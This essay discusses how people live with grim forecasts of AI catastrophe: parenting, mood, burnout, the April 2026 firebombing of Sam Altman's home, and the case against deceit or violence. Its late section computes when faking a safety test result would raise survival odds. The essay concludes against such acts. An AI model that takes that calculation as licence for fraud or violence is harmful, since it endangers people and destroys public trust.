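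In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby, who became a parent in 2024, puts the chance of doom at perhaps 90% to 95% and doesn't know whether the child will reach adolescence. Ruby's wife wrote their daughter a letter saying that they might not be able to offer her a good world, but that they hoped to offer her a good childhood. Their decision doesn't establish what other couples should do, but it shows that two people can take such a forecast seriously without letting it alone decide whether they have a child. Ruby's estimate is relevant only to how short the child's life might be, and whether a short, happy life is worth starting is a separate moral question.

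An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that AI risk should change most people's life plans very little. Its author starts from Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for this century and divides it by five, because detailed predictions about the distant future often fail. The resulting 2% is close to an American's lifetime chance of dying from an opioid overdose, about 1.5%, and far below the 14% chance of dying from cancer. The author knows parents whose children died of overdoses, and thinks it would have been unreasonable for them to forgo having children because of that risk.

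The comparison works for someone who accepts the 2%. But as a commenter pointed out, most of the essay argues that the risk is low, while the title had led him to expect an argument for people who think it is high. Dividing by five is also arbitrary. Applied to Samin's 80%, it gives 16%, and a 16% chance that one's children will die along with everyone else's would worry most parents. Mowshowitz's reasons are more useful to a pessimist because they don't require her to change her forecast first.

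### People who changed course

John Sherman worked in television and video production for decades and, he told Transformer, knew nothing about AI. Then he came across a 2023 *TIME* article by Yudkowsky predicting that everybody on Earth would die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. Sherman now explains extinction risk to the public. Tsimerman, the mathematician whose institute Gowers wrote about, made a similar change.

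"Death With Dignity" had opposite effects on different readers. One wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve the alignment problem. Another said that adopting dying with dignity as a goal would mean giving up emotionally, and that they would not work nearly as hard for it. Both described their feelings within days of reading the post, so their comments don't show what they did over the following year.

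These cases fit Mowshowitz's advice better than they seem to. Changing careers makes sense if the new work has a large enough marginal effect, which can be true whether p(doom) is 10% or 80%, but giving up a pension makes sense only if survival is very unlikely. Sherman could therefore leave his old trade because of an alarming article and still be wise to keep saving.

### Mood and attention

Nate Soares noticed that many people think they have to become grimmer as they learn how much trouble the world is in. He imagines that each person has a "grim-o-meter" with about seven settings, and he argues that it is too crude to connect to the fate of billions of people. It would either stay at the maximum for life or change in response to distant events that have nothing to do with the day's work.

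He suggests using it for local conditions instead, so that people become more serious when the task in front of them gets harder and relax when they have a chance to rest. Someone can look at the state of the world, feel a cold resolve to change it, and then enjoy an afternoon picnic. This advice doesn't require anyone to change their forecast. A campaigner who follows it can tell a minister that the risk is 80% and be good company at dinner without being dishonest in either case.

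*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* divides the problem into four questions: what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel. Ruby advises believing whatever is true, however painful, and continuing to pursue whatever one values, both by enjoying things now and by preparing for a future that may not come. Ruby compares giving up to losing $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire and then burning the last $1,000.

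Ruby doubts that accepting a 90% forecast of catastrophe but never thinking about it is much better than not believing it. Ruby therefore rejects distraction as a remedy, but admits that people should spend well under 100% of their time thinking about the danger. Ruby also draws on therapies that teach patients to tolerate painful emotions without struggling against them. Grief can then be present during a good meal without spoiling it, and it often fades into the background sooner than if one had fought it. Ruby distinguishes accepting an emotion from accepting the situation that caused it, which one should still try to change.

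Soares and Ruby agree that a person can hold a grim forecast and still enjoy an afternoon, but they differ about how much time to spend thinking about it. One commenter thought that Ruby's determination to keep looking resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, with rituals to enforce the belief that doom is likely. This commenter ranks work first, family second and doom third, and does not let doom take over the other two. The commenter also suggested spending a few minutes in private imagining that p(doom) is close to zero, as a therapist might have a patient face something he avoids. Another reader had panic attacks for months after illness and AI news made death feel real for the first time. Advice to look harder could harm people in that state, and Ruby recommends treatment for anyone who can think of nothing else.

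### When fear comes before the forecast

Val's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) suggests that a grim forecast may sometimes follow from a person's feelings rather than cause them. Since childhood, Val's parents had heard predictions that the world was about to end, including one that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Val's father thought that people who could not face their own deaths projected that fear onto the world and came to see ordinary problems as world-ending.

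Val suggests that some people may carry distress from so early in life that they have no words for it, and that this distress affects how dangerous everything looks to them. When they meet others like themselves and agree that the situation is horrifying, they feel heard but not comforted, so they describe it in still more horrifying terms. Val compares the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. They would be describing the danger for its emotional effect, even if it is real.

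Val proposed that if January 2028 arrived and the situation felt much as it did in mid-2025, people worried about AI should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. Commenters objected that this was too early. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought the crisis was most likely between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not contradict them. Another pointed out that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive but very little evidence about how dangerous it will be. Waiting to see whether superintelligence kills everybody would settle the question of danger, but he compared this to pulling a trigger to find out whether the gun is loaded.

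Frightened people and well-informed people might sound the same in 2028. Suppose a group's alarm is equally likely to come mainly from fear or mainly from evidence, and the chance that the group will still be alarmed in 2028 is 95% if the cause is fear and 90% if it is evidence. Finding them still alarmed would raise the probability of the fear explanation only from 50% to 51.4%. Val admits that this explanation is hard to test, and that someone who is sure of the arguments about AI can reasonably set it aside. A similar argument could also easily be made against the calm majority, who would be the biased ones if, as Ruby thinks, people usually adopt whatever belief is most comfortable.

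Part of the theory is testable, though. The essay on life plans reports a higher estimate of the risk of AI killing everyone at three in the morning after two hours on LessWrong than at eleven on a sunny day after coffee. Ruby finds that depression makes every prediction gloomier, and that certainty of doom can be tempting because it hurts less than repeatedly disappointed hope. A forecaster could record her estimate and her mood once a week. If her estimate changed with her mood in weeks without any news about AI, she would know that mood was affecting it and roughly by how much. She still wouldn't know the true risk, because an estimate raised by fear can be correct.

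AI advanced so much between mid-2025 and the end of 2026 that Val's condition for reconsidering looked unlikely to be met. Val also argues that alarm is useful to people in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, alarm will exhaust them long before they find a way out. This argument doesn't depend on the date or on anyone's childhood.

Commenters disagreed about what pace to keep. One, who had slowed down because of burnout, thought people should relax now and work intensely when the end gets closer. Another had worked 50 to 70 hours a week for years and expected to continue whether the deadline moved five years closer or 15 years further away. A third replied that he had talked like that before he burned out. The second commenter's forecast seems to have almost no effect on his effort, whereas Yudkowsky worked hardest when he thought the odds were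 close to even. A few comments aren't enough evidence to tell which pattern lasts longer.

### The attack of April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, setting an outside gate alight but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. According to court documents described by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) of the Associated Press, he opposed AI and had written about "our impending extinction". OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the authorities allege he travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman.

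Prosecutors charged him in state court with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports that a second attempted murder count concerns a security guard. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

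At a hearing on 8 July, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were not seeking diversion at that stage. They say he was suffering from acute psychosis during the attack.

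Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also condemned it and disclosed that the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both groups said he had never been a member.

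Groups that had only ever protested peacefully had to answer for the attacker, and reporters began asking questions about them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney asked the nation to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. The damage was limited, since more than 70 British parliamentarians backed a ban on superintelligence five months later. There is no sign that the attack slowed AI development.

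One attack can't show that grim forecasts make people violent. If the defence is right about the psychosis, the suspect might have fixed on some other danger had he never read about AI. Transformer points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people, and suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. But KRDO quotes an observer who thinks it "not unusual" for such movements to "produce a radical flank". These views are compatible, since a warning that reached 100 million people would still lead to two attacks if only one in 50 million reacted violently.

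Organisations can reduce the danger a little by limiting what they tolerate. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. In November 2025 Stop AI lost contact with one of its associates, feared he might be a danger to himself or others, and warned security staff at the major AI companies.

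### If nearly all hope is gone

In "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky considers whether someone convinced that humanity is doomed may lie or break other moral rules to save it, and he answers no. One of his reasons is that such schemes almost never work. People who think of them tend to dismiss every objection by saying that everyone will die otherwise, so nothing stops them from choosing a bad plan. The schemes also take resources and goodwill from better plans.

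He also argues that lying destroys trust. If good people lie whenever the stakes seem high enough, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even with each other. If a campaign hid how poor the odds were to raise money, and a real chance of survival then appeared, the campaign would have to persuade officials and donors to act quickly, and they would have no reason to believe it.

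Yudkowsky's other argument concerns people who reason badly about consequences. Asked whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, they count only the help to the poor as a consequence. They may wonder what would happen if everybody did this, but they treat that as an objection to judging by consequences. A better reasoner counts it as a consequence, along with the chance of getting caught and the damage to public trust. Yudkowsky advises those who reason badly to stop calculating and ask informally whether the act is good behaviour. Somebody who imagines that attacking an executive would remove one dangerous man from the race makes the same mistake, because she leaves out the companies' other employees, the rivals who would carry on, and the legislators who would become less willing to meet campaigners.

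All these arguments depend on predictions, so they might fail if the forecast is grim enough. Consider a researcher who could fake a test result to frighten governments into halting AI. Let s be the chance of survival if she stays honest, and a the chance that the fraud secures survival. If it fails, it destroys half of whatever hope was left, because officials stop believing genuine warnings. The fraud raises the chance of survival only if

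a + (1 − a) × s/2 > s,

which means that a must be greater than s/(2 − s). At a 20% chance of survival, the fraud would need better than an 11% chance of working. At 1% it would need only 0.5%, and at Yampolskiy's 0.01% about one chance in 20,000. The argument from trust does get weaker as hope shrinks, because there is less hope for the lie to destroy.

Several things still count against the fraud. A person who gives humanity one chance in 10,000 believes that practically every plan will fail, so she needs a reason to think a dishonest plan is the exception. She might also be wrong about the odds. In an earlier example, a researcher whose model gave humanity a 0.1% chance of survival raised that to 3.09% after allowing for a one-in-ten chance that the model was badly mistaken. That raises the success rate the fraud would need from 0.05% to about 1.6%. The harm to victims also does not shrink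 as the forecast worsens, the way the damage to future hopes does. A person killed in an attack loses all the time she had left, even if that was only a few years.

None of this proves that breaking the rules could never have the higher expected value. Someone who counts enough future lives can make a very small chance of success outweigh any certain harm, as Pascal's mugger did. Yudkowsky's assurance about himself doesn't rule out breaking the rules either. He wrote that he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and that he knew no such act would. He called himself only "relatively" safe to be around. His restraint rests partly on a prediction, and a follower who predicted otherwise would not have to show the same restraint.

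The case against violence and deceit needs a moral rule that does not depend on p(doom), as well as the practical arguments. Ordinary morality already has one: people may not attack or defraud others merely because they are convinced it would help. Some philosophers allow exceptions to such rules, but only for acts that would in fact avert a disaster. A pessimist who breaks the rule to prevent extinction has at best a small chance of succeeding, and she estimated that chance herself while afraid.

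Marušić thought a person could make this kind of commitment whatever the evidence about the future, because keeping it is up to her. Making it early also helps, because someone who expects AI news to frighten her can rule out lying and violence while she is calm, like the gambler who has the casino bar him. She can also tell her colleagues, who can then rely on her commitment without asking for her latest estimate.
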